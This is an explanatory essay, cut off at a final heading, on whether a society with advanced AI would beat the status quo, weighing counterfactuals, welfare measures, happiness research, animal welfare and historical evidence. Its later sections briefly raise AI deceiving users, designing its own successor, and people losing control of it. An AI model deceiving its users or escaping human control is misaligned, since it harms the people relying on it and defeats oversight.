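# Would a society with advanced AI be better than the present one? Weighing technological change against the status quo

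## The question and the comparison it requires

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a society with advanced artificial intelligence would be better than the present one. Advanced AI is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, from bookkeeping to scientific research. Its most capable form is superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks a superintelligence on humanity's side could devise cures for all diseases, restore the old to youthful health and help governments avoid wars. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists concerns ranging from the loss of people's economic usefulness and civil liberties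 to human extinction.

AI has improved fast enough to make the question practical. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human would take. In METR's earlier tests that length kept doubling in well under a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added longer and more open-ended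 tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that judgement lags: when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. METR's speed-up estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts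 in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts run far ahead of real work: at an 80% success rate, benchmark projections give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees inside the company and 41 times those Google sees. If Naam is right, people still have to choose, but they have more time to do it.

### Bound to be better, or required to be?

People who ask whether a society with advanced AI would be better often mix two questions. One is whether it is *bound* to be better, meaning that advanced AI leads to a better society whatever people do with it, or at least in every future worth taking seriously. The other is whether it should be *required* to be better, meaning that nobody should run the risks of building advanced AI unless it promises an improvement that makes up for them. Setting this requirement involves no prediction about whether society will improve.

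A person can answer no to the question about necessity and yes to the question about the requirement. In fact, the requirement is useful only to people who doubt the necessity. Drug regulators, for example, insist on evidence of benefit before they license a new drug because many drugs fail to help patients. Someone who thought every new drug was bound to help would see no need for this rule, because they would expect every drug to pass.

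The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement, 71,390 by the site's count, hold a position close to the regulators'. They grant that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but they want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. These conditions concern safety and consent, and a society can meet the safety condition and still be worse to live in. For example, a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could leave everyone else poorer. The demand for public support presumably partly guards against this, since people are unlikely to back a change that they expect to make them worse off.

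Someone could also answer no to both questions. They might think it is beside the point to demand a promise of improvement, either because developers are entitled to build what they like as long as they harm nobody, or because a rival country will build advanced AI anyway.

The requirement is also ambiguous because of the word "promise". If a promise means a guarantee, anyone who denies that AI is bound to improve society must reject building it, and by the same standard must reject most of what people have ever built. A more sensible version requires good enough odds of a large enough gain. A separate dispute is whether the burden of proof about those odds falls on the people who want to build AI or the people who object.

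### Better than what?

A society with advanced AI should be compared with the counterfactual future, meaning what would happen if nobody built advanced AI, or if people built it later. Nobody can choose to keep the status quo, because the world will change whether or not anyone builds advanced AI.

Suppose that average welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, is 100 today and 130 fifty years from now in a society with advanced AI. Medicine is better and goods are cheaper, though the owners of the machines have kept most of the gain. Suppose also that without advanced AI, welfare would have reached 150 by then through ordinary progress in vaccines, crops, schooling and energy, with the benefits spread more widely. People in the AI society live better than their grandparents did, but their average welfare is 20 points lower than it would have been without advanced AI.

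The same mistake can also lead us to reject the better option. If war and disease would have lowered the world without AI to 70, an AI society at 90 is still the better choice, even though it is worse than today's.

This has long been a rule of policy analysis in government. Under the UK government's guidance on appraising public projects, *The Green Book* (2026), officials assess the costs, benefits and risks of different options. Under an earlier edition, quoted in Prospect magazine, they were to value an intervention "compared to continuing with business as usual". In the United States, the Mercatus Center, a research centre, graded federal agencies on whether their analyses of new regulations described the likely state of the world without the regulation, "not just now but in the future". The average score from 2008 to 2010 was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, four scored zero and 15 scored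 one, the score given when an agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence.

Those analysts were working on single regulations. It is much harder to describe what the whole world would be like in half a century without advanced AI. This is probably why people are drawn to comparing with today's world, which is the wrong baseline but one they can observe.

Bostrom uses the point against people who treat not building superintelligence as the safe choice. He argues, correctly, that every option carries risk. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day and other dangerous technologies keep arriving, so he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation. But the same reasoning limits the benefits that supporters of AI can claim. If doctors would have found a cure within ten years anyway, the benefit of AI is having that cure at most ten years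 sooner.

Some philosophers use a more demanding standard, the best future humanity could reach. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* sets out the view that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of what is possible, and that even some that would look fantastically advanced fall far short. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* replies that a world radically better than ours would be worth having even if it were only a small fraction as good as the best one. Both views can be true. Falling short of the best possible future is a reason against building an AI society only if some other available choice would get closer.

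### What people could do instead

"Build it or don't" leaves out most of the choices that people actually defend.

One option is to build soon, with developers going about as fast as they can. This is the present course, and it makes the phrase "status quo" slippery. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, passes on polling by the statement's organisers in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The status quo in that poll is a world in which companies carry on building, not a world without AI. (Campaigners' polls on their own proposals also deserve some suspicion.)

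Another option is to build later. The Future of Life Institute's proposal is one example, because its ban ends once the conditions hold. Developers can take longer to create a system capable of superintelligent work, or they can create it and then hold it back for testing before wide use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban by a treaty of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but on Bostrom's reading even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

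People could also build only some kinds of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems while superintelligence stays prohibited. This option is attractive, but its boundary is unclear. The model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis was not built specifically to prove theorems, and a rule that permits useful general models but forbids their much stronger successors has to set a threshold on a continuous range of capability.

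Finally, people could decide never to build advanced AI. Very few prominent proposals go this far. Never building it would require every later generation to keep to the decision, and would permanently give up whatever only advanced AI could provide. In practice, this option may be hard to tell apart from building later. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one.

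### Weighing a gain against a chance of disaster

None of these options leads to a single known outcome, so comparing them takes some way of handling odds. The standard tool is expected value. List the possible outcomes of an option, give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, multiply, and add up the results:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

The comparison below uses a scale where human extinction is worth 0 and a world that stayed as good as today's would be worth 100. The figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of extinction that exists even without advanced AI.

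| Option | Chance of extinction | Value if it goes well | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon | 20% | 300 | 240 |
| Build ten years later | 5% | 280 | 266 |
| Build only some kinds | 2% | 200 | 196 |
| Never build | 0% | 150 | 150 |

Building soon beats never building by a wide margin here, despite a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. It loses to waiting ten years.

The same numbers give a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead still has the higher expected value. The cutoff for building soon is 50% when the alternative is never building, because half of 300 is 150. Someone who wrongly compared building soon with today's world, at 100, would accept a risk of up to 67%. The cutoff falls to about 11% when the alternative is building ten years later. So a claim that some level of AI risk is "worth it" means little unless the speaker states the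 alternative.

Forethought defines quantities like 300 by comparing gambles. An ideal future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the ideal and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. By this definition, scoring one future at 300 and another at 150 means that a coin flip between the first and extinction is exactly as good as a guarantee of the second. Many people would refuse that coin flip. The arithmetic gives them no reason to accept it, so they should give the AI future a lower score.

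The table should also include disasters other than extinction. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys open questions about the definition, including whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. If such a dictatorship had a 1% chance of collapse, a splendid future would still be possible, so humanity would keep its potential, but most of the future's expected value would be lost.

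Finally, the table doesn't specify whose welfare is counted. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses, count. In the debate over AI timing, that means people now alive. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well. The two views lead to very different assessments of waiting ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 620 million people would die during the wait, and on the person-affecting view, it is a very large loss that they would miss whatever a successful AI could have given them. On the impersonal view, other people will come after them, and cutting the chance of extinction from 20% to 5% protects everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, which matters a good deal when interpreting its conclusions.

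Real figures for such a table have to come from three strands of argument. The first is historical and concerns whether technology has reliably raised welfare in the past. It is the main support for the claim that an AI society is bound to be better. The second concerns who would get the income and the power. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) describes economic writing about displaced workers and owners of capital taking a growing share of income, and political writing about founders who would like to take more decisions out of popular control. The third strand concerns risk, and the dispute is over how large a chance of catastrophe any gain could justify. It includes the fear that autonomous machines might wipe out humanity, which Milanovic places under philosophy.

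## What makes one society better than another

We can say that average welfare would be 130 in one future and 150 in another only if we can measure welfare. Economists have several ways to do this, and a society can look good by one measure and bad by another. Advanced AI would probably widen the disagreements between these measures, because it could raise total income enormously while changing who gets it, how much people work and how long they live.

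### Income, length of life and a measure that combines them

The most common measure is income per person, usually GDP divided by population. Because it is an average, it can rise while most people get poorer. It also leaves out free time and good health. Median income, the income of the person in the middle, avoids the first problem because extra income for billionaires doesn't change it. But it also wouldn't change if the poorest people lost all their income. Life expectancy measures something nearly everyone wants, but it doesn't reflect whether their lives are happy or miserable.

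Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in one number. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or dead in childhood. They then work out what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States exactly as attractive as a random life in the other country. That share, λ, is the other country's welfare. In its simplest form,

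log λ = *u*(*e* − *e*_US)/*e*_US + log(*c*/*c*_US) + (*v* − *v*_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

where *e* is life expectancy, *u* is the value of a year of life in that country, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, and σ² is the variance of log consumption, which measures inequality.

The extra terms make a large difference for France. In 2005 its income per person was 67% of the American level and its consumption only 60%. But French people lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per head of population compared with 877 in the United States, and had less inequality. Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92% of the American level. Russia had 37% of American income but only 21% of American welfare, mostly because Russians died young. Across 13 countries, welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98, so GDP distinguishes rich countries from poor ones well.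 But the median difference between a country's welfare and its GDP per person was around 35%, which is enough to change the ranking of two futures with similar incomes.

Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they leave out illness, public safety, the natural environment and political freedom. Their formula also values free time regardless of why people have it, so a society that lost all its jobs would get the highest possible score for leisure. They also assume steady growth in consumption, with leisure and mortality fixed at each age (Jones and Klenow 2016, *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*), which would poorly describe a country in the middle of a transition to advanced AI.

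### When one person in ten gets rich

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they use a number γ, relative risk aversion, to say how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The standard formula for the utility of consuming *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log *c* when γ = 1

An extra dollar is then worth *c*^(−γ). If γ is 1, a dollar is worth 33 times as much to someone who consumes 30 as to someone who consumes 1,000. If γ is 2, it is worth about 1,100 times as much.

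Suppose everyone now consumes $40,000 a year and would continue to do so without advanced AI. In the AI society, one person in ten consumes $1 million a year and the other nine consume $30,000 each.

| Measure | Everyone at 40 | AI society | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consumption | 40 | 127 | AI society |
| Median consumption | 40 | 30 | Everyone at 40 |
| Average utility, γ = 1 (log *c*) | 3.69 | 3.75 | AI society |
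| Average utility, γ = 2 (−1/*c*) | −0.025 | −0.030 | Everyone at 40 |

The AI society is as good as one where everyone consumes about 43 if γ = 1, but only 33 if γ = 2. The ranking of the AI society against the present one changes at a γ of roughly 1.13. Jones and Klenow use 1 as their benchmark and test 1.5 and 2 as alternatives, so two economists could make ordinary assumptions and disagree about whether this AI society is an improvement.

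With γ = 2, no gain to the tenth person, however large, would make up for the losses of the other nine, because the utility −1/*c* never rises above zero. Anyone who finds that too extreme has reason to choose a lower γ.

One way to choose γ is to ask whether you would swap a certain 40 for a 10% chance of 1,000 and a 90% chance of 30. People who refuse have a γ above 1.13. But a person might accept this gamble for themselves and still object to making nine people poorer so that a tenth person can be rich. Using a single γ means treating these as the same choice.

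A small transfer would also remove this disagreement. If the rich person gave 10% of their consumption to the other nine, the rich person would keep 900 and the others would have about 41 each. The AI society would then do better on every measure in the table, so the choice of measure matters this much only because nobody has made the transfer.

### Does growth make people happier?

Another approach is to ask people how their lives are going. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and to say which step they are on. People can take anything they care about into account, including things that economists' formulas leave out.

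Surveys like this started a fifty-year argument about whether economic growth does people much good. The economist Richard Easterlin set out the problem in 1974. Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) write in *The Easterlin Paradox* that at any one time richer people and countries are happier, but happiness does not trend upward in line with income. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so a pay rise that everybody gets leaves nobody ahead. If this is right, AI could multiply everyone's income and leave them about as satisfied as before.

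Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that the early data were too thin to support this conclusion. In Gallup's 2006 poll of 131 countries, they found a correlation above 0.8 between well-being and the logarithm of GDP per person. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in well-being. They found no levelling off among countries above $15,000 per person, where others had claimed extra income stopped mattering. Well-being rose by about 0.4 standard deviations per unit of log income between countries, and by an average of 0.38 between poorer and richer people within a country. If people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, the rise between countries should have been much smaller.

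Their evidence is weaker on change over time, which is what the paradox is about. In another set of polls, the World Values Survey, happiness and GDP moved in the same direction in 62 of 89 comparisons. Life satisfaction and GDP did so in only 46 of 90, about as often as would be expected by chance. Stevenson and Wolfers suspect that the order of the questions distorted the answers, because in later rounds interviewers asked about household finances just before asking about life as a whole. They also concede that the United States, where happiness had not risen, is a puzzling exception.

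*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that critics mistake recessions and recoveries for long-run trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it moves with GDP in the short run even if decades of growth don't change it. O'Connor finds no meaningful long-run relationship in data covering up to 123 countries. In Nigeria, GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. Even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

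That is larger than it sounds, because a century of extra growth at 1% multiplies income by only 2.7. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) compares rich and poor countries and finds a difference of just 0.6 points on the ladder for the same 2.7-fold difference in income. So O'Connor's largest estimate implies a steeper relationship with income than the one between countries, which nobody disputes. The better argument for the paradox is that the long-run estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Stevenson and Wolfers had already warned against treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there isn't one.

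Oparina and colleagues also think income's effect on happiness depends on how rich a country already is. Using Gallup data for 2009–2019 from over 150 countries, they find that income raises happiness in poor countries, both across countries and over time. In rich countries it has no significant effect once they account for things like health and social support. But money may make people happier partly by paying for better health, and controlling for health hides that effect. The same three economists admit in the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* that causation is hard to establish and that ten years is a short period for studying trends. O'Connor disagrees with them about poor countries, because long-run trends there look no steeper than in rich ones.

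People may also have become happier while grading their lives more harshly. A "10" in 1959 meant the best life someone could imagine then. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) compare what Americans said about their lives at the time with how they later remembered those years, and use the difference to estimate how far the scale had shifted. With this correction, their estimates show American well-being rising substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, more or less in parallel with GDP depending on the assumptions. But they accept that nobody has found a way to separate harsher grading from real adaptation, in which people get used to what they have and feel no better. People may also misremember the past as worse than it felt.

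Recent surveys give little reason to expect that growth alone will make rich countries happier. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares 2023–2025 with 2006–2010 and finds that happiness rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Among Western industrial countries, however, it fell significantly in 15 and rose significantly in only four. AI-driven growth therefore seems most likely to make people happier if much of the income reaches poor countries. In rich countries, AI's effects on people's health and friendships probably matter more than growth.

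### Freedom, and purpose without work

Helliwell and colleagues include freedom to make life choices among six factors that help explain why people in some countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in others. Many people think freedom also matters apart from its effect on satisfaction, and satisfaction surveys can't show whether they are right. In the latest rankings, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States all score 6.82, although people in the first two cannot vote their rulers out. If satisfaction is all that matters, these three societies are equally good. Anyone who finds that hard to accept also has reason to be wary of an AI society that keeps its people content but gives them no say in how it is run.

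Purpose raises a similar problem. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) describes the common belief that a job gives people a sense of direction and self-fulfilment as well as an income. If so, replacing the wages of people who lose their jobs would make up for only part of what they lose. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher sets aside who gets the money and asks what people would do with their lives.

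Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). People who lose their jobs to machines can still raise children, keep fit or learn the piano. But sufficiently advanced technology might also do the parenting better, keep people fit without exercise and give them skills without practice. People would then lose their reasons for doing much of what they now do, and would have to do it for its own sake or invent new goals.

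Many people already live well without paid work, including children, students, many parents and most retired people. Paid work also takes up less of life than people tend to assume. The French average, spread over the whole population, is 535 hours of work a year, about 9% of the 5,840 waking hours that Jones and Klenow count. RethinkX, an organisation that is optimistic about life after employment, says on its *Myth* page that people around the world name family as their main source of meaning, typically ahead of occupation. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* goes further and defends withdrawing from the demands of economic life as a possible way to flourish. His model, which he admits is paradoxical, is Japan's *hikikomori*, people who shut themselves away at home.

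These examples are encouraging, but retired people have usually had a career and often have families who need them. They also chose to stop, or at least expected to. On the other side, happiness falls when unemployment rises, but people who lose their jobs today lose income and status in a society where most others still work. We can't learn much from either group about a society where nobody is needed. The reply does show that paid work isn't necessary for a good life, which defeats the strongest version of the objection. It is weaker against Bostrom's version, where hobbies and parenting have become pointless too.

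### Whose welfare counts?

These measures count only humans, but most people think animal suffering matters at least a little. According to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*, people kill about 900,000 cows, 3.8 million pigs and more than 200 million chickens each day. The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of land livestock, or around 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms, though Our World in Data warns that this estimate is uncertain. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* that fish farmers killed 124 billion fish in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times as many as in 1990.

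Factory farming barely existed a century ago, so the animals in it are part of what has changed while human lives were getting longer and richer. There are now nearly three factory-farmed land animals for every person. Suppose modern growth has improved each person's life by some amount. If each animal's life is worse than no life at all by more than about a third of that amount, then the total welfare of people and these animals has fallen, even without counting fish.

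People can resist this conclusion by giving animals little or no weight. They can also argue that many farmed animals have lives worth living, in which case having more of them is good. This is hard to believe about meat chickens. According to Our World in Data, many of them grow so fast that they struggle to stand after six weeks. Someone who claims that life has improved should at least specify *human* life, or explain why the animals don't change the answer. The same goes for claims about AI. A society that used AI to make factory-farmed meat cheaper could score higher on every measure of human well-being and still be worse overall, while one that used it to replace that meat might be better than those measures show.

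## The argument from past progress

Many people who expect advanced AI to improve society are generalising from history. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Major technologies have raised welfare in the long run.
2. Advanced AI is a technology of the same kind.
3. So advanced AI will probably raise welfare.

This argument is inductive, meaning that it reasons from observed cases to an unobserved one. Even if both premises are true, they make it only probable that AI will improve society. But a good chance of a better society would still be worth a lot.

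### Two good centuries

The evidence for the first premise is impressive. Kapanadze (2026) uses Our World in Data's figures in *Robotize this* to show that income per person stayed between 1,100 and 1,300 international dollars a year (a unit that adjusts for prices) from 1 CE until 1820. It has since grown about 15-fold, to more than $18,000. In the countries that industrialised first, it grew 25 to 30 times. People also work less. In the 1870s, Europeans and Americans usually worked 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week, with no right to a holiday.

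Health also improved greatly. By the usual estimates, about four in ten children born around 1800 died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 now. Global life expectancy rose from about 30 years to about 73. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from around three-quarters in 1820 to around a tenth. The early figures are rough, but no plausible error in them would reverse the trend.

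Inventors didn't keep most of these gains. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to customers through lower prices. He used productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001 to measure how far innovation had cut costs, then estimated how much of the saving companies kept as extra profit. They kept about 7% at first, and that share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. The estimate is an average for an economy where companies could usually copy each other. A company that could stop rivals from copying its advanced AI might keep far more.

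The argument rests on a short record. In the eighteen centuries before 1820, people acquired windmills, printing presses and ocean-going ships, but average income hardly changed because the population grew almost as fast as output. According to Kapanadze, output outpaced population growth for the first time during the Industrial Revolution. The period of rising incomes therefore covers only about 200 of the 12,000 years since people began farming. An economist in 1800 who generalised from the past would have predicted that new machines would leave incomes unchanged, and would have been badly wrong. Advanced AI could break the pattern again, for better or worse.

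### What farming did to farmers

Farming was probably the most important technological change before industry, and it is the hardest case for the first premise. Skeletons give some idea of its effects on people, because childhood hunger and disease can stunt growth and leave defects in tooth enamel. Discover's *Grain disease and innovation* describes a 1984 survey in which health declined in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. In the Nile basin, the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40% to 70%, according to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a later review of 14 analyses, covering populations from Europe to South America, that found people getting shorter. In some other places, people stayed the same height or grew taller.

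Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They estimated these average heights from leg bones:

| Period | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers, about 7100–5800 BC | 171.2 cm | 157.5 cm |
| Early farmers, about 5300–4600 BC | 163.4 cm | 152.0 cm |
| Bronze Age, about 2300–1450 BC | 164.6 cm | 154.4 cm |
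| Iron Age, about 850 BC–AD 100 | 163.5 cm | 152.8 cm |
| Early Middle Ages, about AD 800–850 | 166.6 cm | 158.5 cm |

Women took about 6,000 years to regain the foragers' height, and the medieval men were still 4.5 cm shorter. That's around 240 generations.

This comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The foragers lived beside the Danube, ate a lot of fish and seem to have been taller than foragers in Western Europe. The sample also includes only 17 medieval men. The early farmers may have been shorter partly because they had different ancestors.

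Ancient DNA helps with this last problem. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. The first farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than expected, relative to earlier foragers. People had regained 3.3 cm by the Iron Age, thousands of years later. But when the researchers adjusted for ancestry, the gap between farmers and foragers fell to 2.8 cm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature*, studied a larger sample of 659 people and found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than foragers, at least partly for genetic reasons. They doubt that farming caused a systematic decline in height.

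Farming's effect on height may have depended on where people lived. For *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites and found that in several regions people were getting shorter before they began farming. Heights were fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated their own crops and mixed farming with foraging for a long time. In Central and Northern Europe, heights later rose, around the time natural selection was spreading the ability to digest milk in adulthood.

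How people fared under early farming also depended on their sex. Samantha Cox and colleagues studied 1,535 early European farmers and found that women in north-central Europe were short even though their genetic scores for height matched the men's (Scimex, *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people*). Macintosh and colleagues note that women in these communities ate less animal protein, had worse teeth and died younger than men. Averaging men's and women's heights together would hide much of this.

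Height is also an imperfect measure of welfare. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that Mediterranean farmers were smaller than foragers but that their population grew. The farmers may have used energy to have children and fight disease instead of to grow. If creating more people with decent lives makes the world better, farming was more beneficial than we would conclude from height alone.

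My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it put a number on the loss. — 

Early farmers in many places were probably less healthy than foragers, though researchers still dispute by how much. Where health did suffer, it took thousands of years to recover. The first premise still holds, since without farming there would be no cities or vaccines, but hundreds of generations died before the long-term benefits arrived.

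### Machines and the laws that came with them

Technology also gets credit for improvements it didn't produce alone. Child deaths fell because scientists developed vaccines, but also because governments built sewers and paid nurses. Kapanadze lists pensions, paid leave and the ban on child labour among the benefits that appeared as mechanisation advanced. Machines made these easier to afford, but legislators still had to pass the laws, often under pressure from workers whose labour both employers and states needed.

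Kapanadze accepts that new technology creates losers as well as winners, and blames inefficient institutions for the unevenness. That may be right, but then institutions should also get some of the credit when the gains spread. In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades during the early Industrial Revolution, so the machines clearly weren't enough by themselves to spread the gains.

The first premise therefore needs the qualification that technology has raised welfare where institutions shared out the benefits and dealt with the harms. Anyone who applies the premise to AI has to predict how institutions will act as well as what AI will do.

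### Is advanced AI the same kind of technology?

The share of American workers in farming fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. In Kapanadze's account, combine harvesters displaced farm workers, who then found jobs in factories and services. Shipping containers cut the cost of loading a tonne of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16 and nearly eliminated dockers' jobs, but they made trade so cheap that the world gained overall. In both cases, machines took over some kinds of work and left people plenty of others.

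Advanced AI could do most of the office jobs that displaced workers might move into. It could also design its own successor or deceive its users, which a combine harvester can't do. American farm employment shrank over a century, which gave farmers' children time to train for other work.

An optimist can fairly reply that every major technology was new in some way. Electricity wasn't much like the steam engine, and people who insist that this time is different have often been wrong. But a difference matters when it removes the reason earlier technologies turned out well. If displaced workers did fine because there was other work that only people could do, the precedent doesn't apply to a machine that can do that work too.

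The answer also depends on whether we compare advanced AI to labour-saving machines, which have a good record, or to the arrival of a more capable competitor, which has a terrible one. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that superior technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* displace the Neanderthals, and that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The comparison with machines fits if people keep control of advanced AI, but the Neanderthals may be the better comparison if people lose control. We can't tell from history which will happen, so the second premise is much weaker than the first.

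### One bad ball in the urn

Bostrom's paper also gives a more general reason to distrust the record. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

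Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, partly by luck. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but other scientists would rediscover the method and some people would hide the materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city and would be able to do it.

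A black ball could also work in other ways:

- A weapon could give such an advantage to whoever strikes first that frightened governments attack.
- Millions of people could each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as with carbon emissions, until the total is ruinous.
- A technology could carry a hidden danger that everyone overlooks.

Advanced AI could plausibly be dangerous in more than one of these ways. It might help a small group make a pathogen, or rival states might rush to deploy it before it is safe. Developers might also wrongly agree that it is safe.

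Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also thinks that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and disastrous in itself. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a response to the paper, says that critics often misread Bostrom as claiming that we need mass surveillance now, when his claim is that we would need it if a sufficiently deadly biotechnology existed.

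How reassuring is a long run of harmless draws? Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, argue that if the hypothesis is correct, somebody needs to assess the risk. A textbook calculation shows why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose we start with no idea what share of the balls are black and treat every share as equally likely. After *n* harmless draws,

chance that the next ball is black = 1/(*n* + 2)

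chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 100 harmless draws, the next ball has about a 1% chance of being black, but there is about a 50% chance of at least one black ball in the next hundred. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation starts with even odds that the first ball is black, which is far too gloomy, and treats a new dishwasher and a new virus as equally risky. But it does show that even after a long harmless record, a small risk from each new invention can add up to a large risk over many. This is also true in a world without advanced AI, where people would keep inventing other things.

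### Nobody remembers their own extinction

A record without disasters is even weaker evidence that technology won't cause extinction, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice. This is a selection effect, meaning that how we get the evidence rules out some of the possible results.

Suppose there are 200 planets, each with one civilisation. On 100 of them every invention is safe, while on the other 100, inventions wipe out 90 of the civilisations. Historians in all 110 surviving civilisations would find that no invention had ever destroyed their species, whichever kind of planet they lived on.

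Survival may still be some evidence of safety. Of the 110 surviving civilisations, 100 are on safe planets. A historian who reasons as if they were picked at random from the survivors should be about 91% confident that their planet is safe, up from 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason this way, especially if there is only one civilisation to pick from. How much the selection effect weakens the record as evidence therefore depends on an unsettled question about probability.

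Survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave no witnesses. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the population, which would leave 85% alive to remember it. The absence of any such disaster from technology is therefore evidence that they have been uncommon, though people have had weapons powerful enough to cause one quickly for only a few decades.

### Near misses and better safeguards

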